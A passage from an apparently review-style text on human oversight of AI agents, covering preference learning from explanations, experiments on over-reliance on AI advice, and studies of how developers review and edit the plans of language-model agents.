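Anchoring may be less of a problem when a supervisor judges their own priorities, since they know those better than the agent does. But a supervisor who is unfamiliar with the area is in much the same position as a worker who knows little about incomes. The agent could reduce the risk by asking for the supervisor's judgement before showing its own, as Ghai and colleagues suggest.

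### Checking reasons before they matter

A wrong reason may do no harm until the situation changes. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which a driver stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The car might learn to stop for pedestrians whether or not they have dogs, only for pedestrians with dogs, for any pedestrian or dog, or for everything, including leaves and plastic bags. All four rules fit the recordings, but the driver meant to stop for any pedestrian or dog. A car that had learned to stop only for pedestrians, or only for pedestrians with dogs, might not stop for a dog on its own.

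The REVEALE method lets a person test what the agent has learned without waiting for a stray dog to appear. The person chooses a familiar situation, such as the pedestrian with dogs, and asks the agent to explain how it values that situation. The agent gives the reward and how much each feature contributes to it. If dogs contribute almost nothing, the person can reject the explanation even though the car would have stopped. The agent then shows two explanations based on other values that fit the recordings, and the person picks the one closer to what they meant. The agent updates its values and repeats the process until the person approves every explanation.

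If the reward is a weighted sum and the explanations show the weights, each choice between two random explanations rules out half of the remaining possibilities on average. Removing a fraction x of them therefore takes

number of choices = log₂(1 / (1 − x)),

so seven choices would remove more than 99%. Explanations that show how strongly a feature matters, but not whether it is good or bad, are less useful. In one simulated task, such explanations revealed that lava was important but left the agent unable to tell whether to avoid it.

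Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five simulated tasks, where it predicted preferences in new situations better than methods that learned only from demonstrations. Those methods stopped improving after 128 demonstrations in the simpler tasks and 1,024 in the harder ones, because the demonstrations never included the unfamiliar situations. However, REVEALE used 64 choices between explanations in the simpler tasks and 256 in the harder ones, many more than a busy supervisor would make. The researchers also assumed that the person and the agent would agree on which explanations were similar, which has yet to be confirmed with people.

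### What each answer adds

The scouts' update rule can show the difference that a reason makes. In the earlier worked round, a rejection taught the scouts mainly that circuits matter, even if the commander objected only to losing the gold. If the scouts know the reason, they can leave the other features out of both the predicted chance of acceptance and the update:

| | Time saved | Circuits investigated | Tiles explored | Gold collected |
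|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the verdict | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After a rejection without a reason | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| After a rejection because of the gold | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The reason keeps the weight on circuits from rising, although the weight on gold rises only slightly faster.

The scouts would make the same update if they had first asked the commander to judge the route only by its gold, but then the scouts would be choosing the feature instead of the commander. When the agent chooses, the supervisor's answer still carries at most one bit, and it is useful only if the agent asked about the right feature. A supervisor who chooses one of four features as the reason can add up to two more bits. Marking each of the four as relevant or irrelevant could add four, but Ghai and colleagues' results suggest that people would seldom mark them all.

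| Answer | What it tells the agent | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the proposal is acceptable overall | Weigh all the features together |
| Answer about a named feature | How to handle the feature the agent asked about | Understand what the agent means and set other concerns aside |
| Corrected reason | Which part of the agent's reasoning is wrong | Read the explanation, find the fault and describe it |

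Recent systems let people give reasons in ordinary language, as programmers do when they comment on a coding agent's plan. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. If people always choose a large red box over a small blue one, the robot may learn to prefer red. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to the choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". It separates the part of the robot's representation of each motion that matches the reason from the rest, and trains the robot to attribute the choice to the matching part. Under changed conditions, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods.

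Words convey amounts less well. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore uses language to identify which features matter and demonstrations to learn how much they matter. This approach suits the comments that Ghai and colleagues collected, since "somewhat less" gives a direction but no number.

*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) provides some evidence that people can also correct a system's account of what it has learned. In the study, 20 people taught a system shared physical activities by demonstrating and describing them. The system explained what it had learned in the same form, and the participants corrected it. After correction, the system's programs were 16.7% more complete on average, although most participants had time for only one round. Eighteen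 of the 20 found correcting the system easy. The study compared the corrected programs with their earlier versions, so some of the gain might have come from any second round of teaching.

An agent also has to decide how far to trust a stated reason, because people may leave out part of it, so Hwang and colleagues built two versions of their method. The strict version assumes that the stated reason alone affected the choice, and works best when a few reasons explain most choices. The looser version assumes only that the stated reason mattered most, which is safer when people have many reasons and mention just one.

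Neither version of a reason helps much if the agent has no feature that represents it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that designers cannot realistically list in advance everything that people might care about, and that better representations require more human effort. The scouts, for example, have no weight for noise. If a commander rejects a route because it is too noisy, and they cannot add that weight, they have to ignore the reason or attribute the rejection to one of their four existing goals.

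## Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

So far, explanations have mostly helped agents learn what people want. A supervisor also has to catch the agent's mistakes, such as overestimating how much time a route will save. Reading the agent's reasons should make this easier, and researchers have often tested whether it does. They usually use questions with known answers so that they can count the mistakes people miss.

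### Accuracy, confidence, time and workload

Accuracy is the share of an agent's proposals that people judge correctly. Many experiments also measure how confident people feel, how long they take, and how demanding they find the task. These measures often diverge. For example, an explanation can save time and raise confidence without making people more accurate.

Accuracy itself depends on two rates: how often people accept good proposals, and how often they reject bad ones. If q is the share of proposals that are good,

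accuracy = q × share of good proposals accepted + (1 − q) × share of bad proposals rejected.

Accepting a bad proposal is called over-reliance. The invented figures below compare supervisors who get no explanation, a persuasive explanation, or an explanation that is easy to check.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 80% | 90% | 90% |
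| Bad proposals accepted | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Accuracy if the agent is right 80% of the time | 76% | 78% | 88% |
| Accuracy if the agent is right 50% of the time | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| Chance that a proposal is good after an acceptance, starting from even odds | 67% | 56% | 82% |

The persuasive explanation halves the share of mistakes that the supervisor catches, from 60% to 30%. With a fairly reliable agent, overall accuracy still rises slightly, because most proposals are good and the supervisor accepts more of them. An experiment that reported only overall accuracy would make this explanation look helpful. The explanation would also make the supervisor's acceptances less informative to an agent that learns from them.

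### Explanations that make people agree

Several early experiments found that people did better with explained advice than alone, but the systems giving the advice were much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with a program's help, while the program alone managed 87%. Anything that made people agree with the program more often would have raised their score.

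Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the program were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the program's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for logic questions it was a short argument the researchers had prepared.

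On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the program was 84% accurate. People who saw the program's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

This was partly because two effects cancelled out. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the program's answer tended to make people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people when the program was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious errors taught participants to trust it less.

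The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the program's answer when the program was confident and for its two most likely answers when it was not. As intended, people then agreed with the program less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not improve, and they still had to work out which of the uncertain answers were wrong.

### Making people think first

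People may accept a bad recommendation because they don't think about it closely. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are meant to make people engage with one. The first asked people to decide before they saw the recommendation, the second made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

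The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. It also suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Some people saw the AI's advice immediately, some encountered one of the forcing functions, and some had no help.

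| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation immediately did far worse than people who had no help. The forcing functions narrowed this gap but hardly changed overall accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. A quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, and the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%.

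Forcing functions did not make the task feel harder, though people found the system more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they trusted and liked least. A designer who picks the interface people say they prefer might therefore let more mistakes through.

The benefit also varied between people. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% among those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among the rest, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant change.

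### Making answers easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice about effort. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile when

chance that it is wrong × loss from accepting it if it is wrong > cost of checking it.

Assuming a check always finds the right answer, an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough that people choose to do it. It won't help if people could easily have solved the problem without it, or if reading it takes as much work as solving the problem from scratch.

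The researchers tested this with mazes in five studies involving 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one could be reached. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

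Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving the maze alone took much more effort, but not in small or medium ones. In a second study, the AI wrote the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. It did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation.

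In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after going through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, and a real system that could detect its own illegal step would not need a person to point it out. Still, the result shows that people reject bad advice when they can easily see it is wrong.

People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that always finds the right exit is worth an average of ten cents at the higher rate but only 0.2 cents at the lower one. Participants in poorly paid online experiments may therefore over-rely on AI partly because they have little to lose.

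Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that earlier experiments had mixed results because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Highlighting the most positive sentence in a film review shows what influenced a program, but it doesn't verify that the review is positive, because the rest might be negative. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify the answer.

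Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that explanations let people check the answer, people and the system together did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, seeing just the system's answer and confidence produced the same benefit. These results fit the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and classifying them beforehand would be a stronger test.

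Checkable explanations can make even a poor adviser useful. If a person can always tell whether the system is right, and otherwise solves the problem alone, then

combined accuracy = system's accuracy + (1 − system's accuracy) × person's accuracy.

In Fok and Weld's example, a system that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. This calculation leaves out the time they spend checking the system's wrong answers, and that time could easily outweigh such small gains.

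An explanation may also let people verify less than it seems to. A path through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest one. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit to check which is nearest. A supervisor judging whether a plan is the best available has the same problem. This may be why Sukkerd and colleagues' descriptions of alternative routes helped people notice when a robot's plan did not suit their priorities.

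Most proposals also mix facts with priorities. When a scout says that a route will save time but explore fewer tiles, the commander can judge whether that trade is worthwhile, but can't easily check the forecast. A clear explanation can help a supervisor notice that an agent has its priorities wrong, but leave a wrong prediction hidden unless it also includes the evidence behind the prediction. Some players in Luebbers and colleagues' treasure hunt received explanations with that evidence.

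When people use an explanation to catch mistakes, it doesn't matter much whether it describes how the agent really reached its answer. A proof that someone finds after reaching an answer is just as easy to check as one that led them to it. This matters more when the supervisor wants to correct the agent's reasoning, as in Teso and Kersting's experiments.

Fok and Weld also question whether every acceptance of a wrong answer should count as bad judgement. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time works with a system that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the system is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld propose judging people by whether they relied on whoever was more likely to be right, themselves or the system, given what they knew at the time. Researchers can still count the mistakes that get through, but that count alone doesn't show whether people used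 the advice poorly.

### What the 106-experiment analysis compared

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. The researchers expressed the differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

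People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). On the measures in these experiments, giving the whole task to the stronger partner would have been better on average.

The outcome depended on who the stronger partner was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46 against the people alone). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment shows both patterns with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

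| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a supervisor's knowledge of the task may matter more than the form of the explanation.

Whether the AI explained itself had no significant effect on either comparison. Explanations may still help in some cases, because the analysis compared experiments that differed in many other ways and put all explanations in one category, which could hide a benefit limited to explanations that people can check. Most of the experiments also weighted all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

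Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

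This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people caught more mistakes, because explanations can also raise accuracy by making people accept more good proposals, as the persuasive explanation did in the invented example. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory because they tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests. Studies with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

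### Operators who supervise several vehicles

Experiments on people who direct unmanned vehicles have produced more positive results. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, an Air Force research system that lets one operator manage several vehicles. The operator chooses a "play" that represents the mission's goal, agents work out ways to carry it out, and the operator can change any part of the play at any time. This resembles the exchange between the commander and the scouts, except that the operator can edit a plan as well as accept or reject it.

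Researchers in this field usually study *agent transparency*, which covers more than reasons. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes a widely used model by Chen and colleagues with three levels of information:

1. what the agent is doing, what its goals are and what it plans to do;
2. why it is doing this, and what its limitations are;
3. what it expects to happen, and how likely it is to succeed or fail.

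Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in a 2016 experiment. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan to an operator of several vehicles. The first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because the agent had not considered outside information, such as the commander's intentions. When the display included more levels of transparency, operators performed better and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or having a higher workload.

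Other experiments also found benefits, though not all did. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 studies. Nine measured *situation awareness*, or how well a person understands what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Transparency either improved it or made no difference. In one study of helicopter crews working with unmanned vehicles, people understood the situation better when symbols showed the agent's reasoning, the outcomes it predicted and its uncertainty. In another, operators in a nuclear control room benefited from hearing and seeing what the automation was doing. The review concludes that transparency is a promising way to improve performance without adding to workload when people supervise agents or respond to their proposals.

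These results may differ from Bansal and colleagues' partly because the agents made different kinds of mistakes. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, operators had relevant information that the agent had not used. If the agent listed what it had considered, an operator could compare the list with the mission's instructions and notice what was missing. In a review task, the person and the program read the same text, so highlighting some of the words gives the person nothing new to compare. If the verification account is right, explanations should help in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but make little difference in the review task.

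The comparison groups also differed. Bansal and colleagues showed the program's confidence to everyone who had its help, and tested what an explanation added. In the transparency model, uncertainty is part of what the agent reveals. Some of the benefit for vehicle operators might therefore come from knowing how likely a plan is to fail. Bansal and colleagues would not have counted that benefit as an effect of explanation.

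Situation awareness is also a different outcome from accuracy, because an operator may understand exactly what an agent intends to do and still misjudge whether it is a good idea. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would have to vary them separately in the same task.

### Reviewing the work of a language-model agent

A language-model agent that has searched dozens of web pages is harder to check than one that has drawn a single path, because its answer may depend on a small assumption somewhere in a long record of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes made by Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large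 technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, but only three of the participants noticed. Many participants found the record wordy and repetitive, and some looked into it only when the final answer seemed suspicious.

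The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation version justified the answer in a few sentences, with links to annotated screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, such as which ticket prices applied.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
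| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 391 | 390 | 525 |

Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the variation. Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong price in one of them. Participants who saw only the specification sometimes felt lost, though, and went back to the full record more often than those who saw either of the other two summaries.

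For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Each of the 12 participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
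|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when they caught a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers (seconds) | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | about 0 to 1.88 |

The time saving of 0.65 therefore applies only when participants correctly rejected an answer. The average saving across all answers was 12 seconds. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was higher with the new display only because participants accepted all 24 right answers, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary record.

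The new display did not change how many mistakes people missed, but it made them more confident when they missed one. With only 12 people, the intervals are wide, so a larger study might well find a different effect on accuracy. If the rise in confidence is real, it could matter in practice, because people who feel sure of an answer are probably less likely to look again or ask a colleague.

The display's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met. People can use such a list to see what to check, but it can also look as if someone has already checked it. Testing each requirement independently would make the ticks better evidence.

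### Cited sources and long reasoning traces

Links to sources let people check a language model's claim against something the model didn't write. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from the model. When the model provided sources, people relied less on wrong answers. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, since a fluent explanation may contain nothing the reader can check.

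Sources help people catch mistakes only if they contain the relevant facts and people open them. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants did not always look at all the screenshots offered as evidence, and some took the presence of evidence as a reason to accept a wrong answer. One participant objected that citations limit the reader to the sources the agent chose. Readers can use them to confirm what the agent found, but not to learn whether a better source would have contradicted it. Participants wanted the agent to say what it had looked for and failed to find.

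Showing people more of an agent's reasoning does not necessarily help them catch its mistakes. Many models produce a reasoning trace, which is text written while working towards an answer. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fernandes and colleagues which found that wordy traces can make people perform worse and judge their own performance poorly. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents every day, and ten said they often watched an agent work to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but participants mostly found the traces hard to follow.

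Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat window that reads the agent's trace and picks out decisions the user never specified. In a study, 16 people used it while an agent made a web application or a video. Sidecar helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work, and they felt more involved in what the agent was doing. They also reported a higher mental workload. They welcomed the extra thinking about the task, but some of the effort went into working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the agent's current work, especially when those suggestions concerned steps too far ahead.

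## Reviewing the plans of language-model agents

People who used Sidecar found gaps in their instructions while the agent was working. Plan review lets a supervisor read, change or reject a whole plan before the agent starts, so they may find such gaps sooner.

### From a request to an approved plan

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a trash folder to a bookmark manager, so that users can recover what they delete. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how the plan modes of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor handle such a request. The agent reads the relevant files, looks for the code they depend on, and runs commands to trace how data moves through the program. It then writes a plan that lists the files it intends to change and describes the changes. The developer can ask questions, request changes, reject the plan or, in some tools, edit the text directly. The agent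 revises the plan until the developer approves it, and only then edits the code. Tools such as GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro split the plan into a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the developer reviews each before the agent writes the next.

Some research systems give the supervisor finer control over the plan. Cocoa and Magentic-UI, the web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, let people add, rewrite or delete individual steps. Cocoa users can also do some steps themselves, inspect intermediate results and change the plan while the work is under way.

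Developers review plans for only some tasks. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, who planned large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive code more carefully but often sent small changes straight to the agent. Small changes may make up much of the work developers give to agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers of production software usually delegated small tasks, which an agent could typically finish within about a minute.

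### What an edit tells the agent

If the developer rejects the trash-folder plan, the agent learns only that something is wrong with it. In a ten-step plan, a comment on one step also shows where the problem is, which can give the agent up to 3.3 more bits of information. An edit also shows what the developer wants instead, such as keeping deleted bookmarks in the trash for 30 days.

Knowing the alternative can reverse what the agent learns. In an earlier example, a commander who cared mostly about speed rejected a route that saved 0.4 units of time, because another route would save 0.7. The scouts drew the wrong conclusion and cut the weight on time from 0.25 to 0.20. Suppose the commander had instead redrawn the route to save 0.7, even though this meant passing by a further 0.2 units of circuits. The scouts could then infer that the commander preferred the new route to the old one. The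 same update rule, applied to the differences between the two routes, would raise the weight on time to 0.28 and lower the weight on circuits to 0.22.

The steps that a supervisor leaves unchanged are much weaker evidence. Suppose that 10% of steps are wrong, and that the supervisor corrects 80% of the wrong steps they read and never changes a right one. The chance that an unchanged step is wrong falls to 2% if they read every step, but only to 6% if they read half. Supervisors may read less than half. Six of the ten practitioners described skimming plans or otherwise reviewing them quickly, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One of them estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

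Edits and comments also tend to show what to change but not why. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 178 messages that people wrote to get faulty plans changed. Of these, 169 were instructions, such as to split a step in two, and only nine described what was wrong. An agent can use an instruction to fix the current plan, but it has to guess whether the same preference applies to the next one.

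### Approved plans at Atlassian

The software company Atlassian has tested plan review on real work. Its system, HULA, takes a task from the company's issue tracker, Jira, and finds the files that probably need changing. It then writes a plan for each file. Engineers can correct the list of files, edit the plan, or add instructions and have HULA rewrite it. After they approve the plan, a second agent writes the code. In *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024) followed 663 issues through these stages. This took two months, according to Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*.

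| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer starts HULA | 663 | – |
| HULA writes a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approves the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA writes code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer submits the code for review | 95 | 25% |
| Team merges the code | 56 | 59% |

Only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. The other 87% were not necessarily all bad, because some engineers may have been trying out the system or may have finished the work by hand. But engineers risked little by approving a plan, since they could still discard the code. In a survey, 41% of engineers agreed that HULA's plans matched the issue accurately. Engineers approved HULA's plans at a higher rate than users at Anthropic, who reject 39% of plans, but neither rate measures how many approved plans were good.

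HULA's plans needed checking. In tests without human help, its planner found 86% of the files that needed changing in a set of open-source issues, but only 30% in Atlassian's own. The median open-source description was about four times as long. Colleagues often leave out what everyone on the team knows, and a plan review lets someone add it. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had seen an agent base a plan on an impossible connection between two systems, because the rule against it was buried in another team's wiki.

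### When involvement helps

Whether people improve the plans they review depends on where the fault is. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six simulated errands. Some could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could approve or change each action as the assistant carried out the plan. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the original plans were sound and three had flaws. The table shows how often the errands ended correctly.

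| Errand | Quality of original plan, from 1 to 5 | Neither | Edit the plan | Check the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
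| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| **Average** | | **54%** | **47%** | **53%** | **56%** |

Editing clearly helped only in the currency task. The assistant took exactly one action for each main step, but the plan put both transactions in a single step, so the assistant always missed one. People who split the step fixed the problem. In the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing significantly lowered the success rate. Editing also lowered the average quality of all three sound plans, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

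Checking the assistant's actions clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The plan for that task was sound, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, which reading the plan couldn't have revealed. Involvement in either the plan or the actions made the work more demanding.

Newer models write faulty plans much less often. When He, Kim and colleagues gave three models the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and 16 that the system could not read, while GPT-5-mini wrote 5 faulty plans. A supervisor who edits freely therefore has less to gain than in 2025, but can still make a good plan worse.

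### Trust in plausible plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The unedited currency plan never produced one, yet only 11–20% of the people who had to use it distrusted it. The unedited television repair plan succeeded less than half of the time, and only 3–10% of the people who had to use it distrusted it. Letting people edit the plans did not significantly improve their judgement of any flawed plan. The researchers conclude that people can trust a flawed plan because it seems plausible.

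Their scoring exaggerates the problem in one case. They counted people as wrong for trusting the credit card plan, which had a flaw, but the unedited plan worked 72–78% of the time. The currency plan is better evidence, although its flaw was unusual. A step that tells someone to make two exchanges is sensible in plain English. To see the fault, participants had to remember from a tutorial that the assistant would perform only one action per step. They may have judged the plan as if a person would carry it out.

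### Repairing a plan known to be faulty

People still struggle when they have to repair a plan. In the main study by He, Kim and colleagues, 13 employees of a research lab worked on plans for a team of four agents, which handled code, mathematics, web searches and common sense. Each plan was a diagram with boxes for the subtasks and lines showing which results passed between them. Participants had to correct the plan and use it to answer a question, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average.

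With basic tools, participants could comment on the whole plan or edit the diagram by hand, and they answered 71% of the questions correctly. More advanced tools also let them comment on a selected part and split or merge steps automatically, and with these they answered 63% correctly. The difference is only four answers out of 52, so it doesn't show that the extra tools did harm. The advanced tools also made editing the diagram less mentally demanding and slightly reduced the average number of rounds of editing and running the plan, from 3.6 to 3.4. The finished plans scored 2.9 and 2.8 out of 3 for containing the essential steps, but roughly a third of the answers were still wrong, so a reviewer who checks only that nothing is missing will overlook many errors.

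A further experiment, without participants, suggests why comments on part of a plan are hard to use. The researchers introduced faults into sound plans and gave a language model instructions for repairing them. On mathematics problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but 55% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. When the fault was a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%, probably because a new step usually has to connect to others outside the selection. However, when the model rewrote the whole plan, it sometimes altered steps that were already right. One participant in the earlier study compared this kind of rewriting to rolling dice. It might be better for the supervisor to comment on one place and for the agent to revise whatever depends on it and mark the changes.

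### Structured plans

Waypoint, the system that Felder and colleagues built, works roughly like this. The developer attaches comments to particular passages, and the agent uses them all to produce a new version of the plan. The plan also has a fixed structure, which separates four things a reviewer might want to question:

- what the agent inspected and what it could not reach;
- its assumptions, each with its evidence or a note that there is none;
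- its main decisions, with the alternatives it rejected;
- the tests or human checks that will show whether each phase is complete.

Details that only the agent needs stay collapsed. The developer can reject an assumption or decision directly but does not have to confirm each one.

Sixteen developers each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. The researchers treated each request, question or endorsement from the developers as a separate intervention.

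| Subject of the intervention | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Required behaviour of the software | 15 | 7 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Approval of a particular passage | 8 | 0 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| How to write the code | 6 | 7 |
| Managing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | **83** | **54** |

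Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The extra time seems to have been productive, since developers made one request about tests or behaviour every 8 minutes with Waypoint, compared with one every 10 minutes with ordinary plan mode. However, seven of the 32 sessions contained no intervention.

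Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 out of 5, against 3.38), and 15 of the 16 felt that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. A three-question quiz showed no significant difference in understanding, but it was a weak test because two of the questions were about Karakeep's existing code, which a better plan need not explain. Still, Waypoint could have raised developers' confidence without improving their understanding of the plan.

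### Whether the agent follows the approved plan

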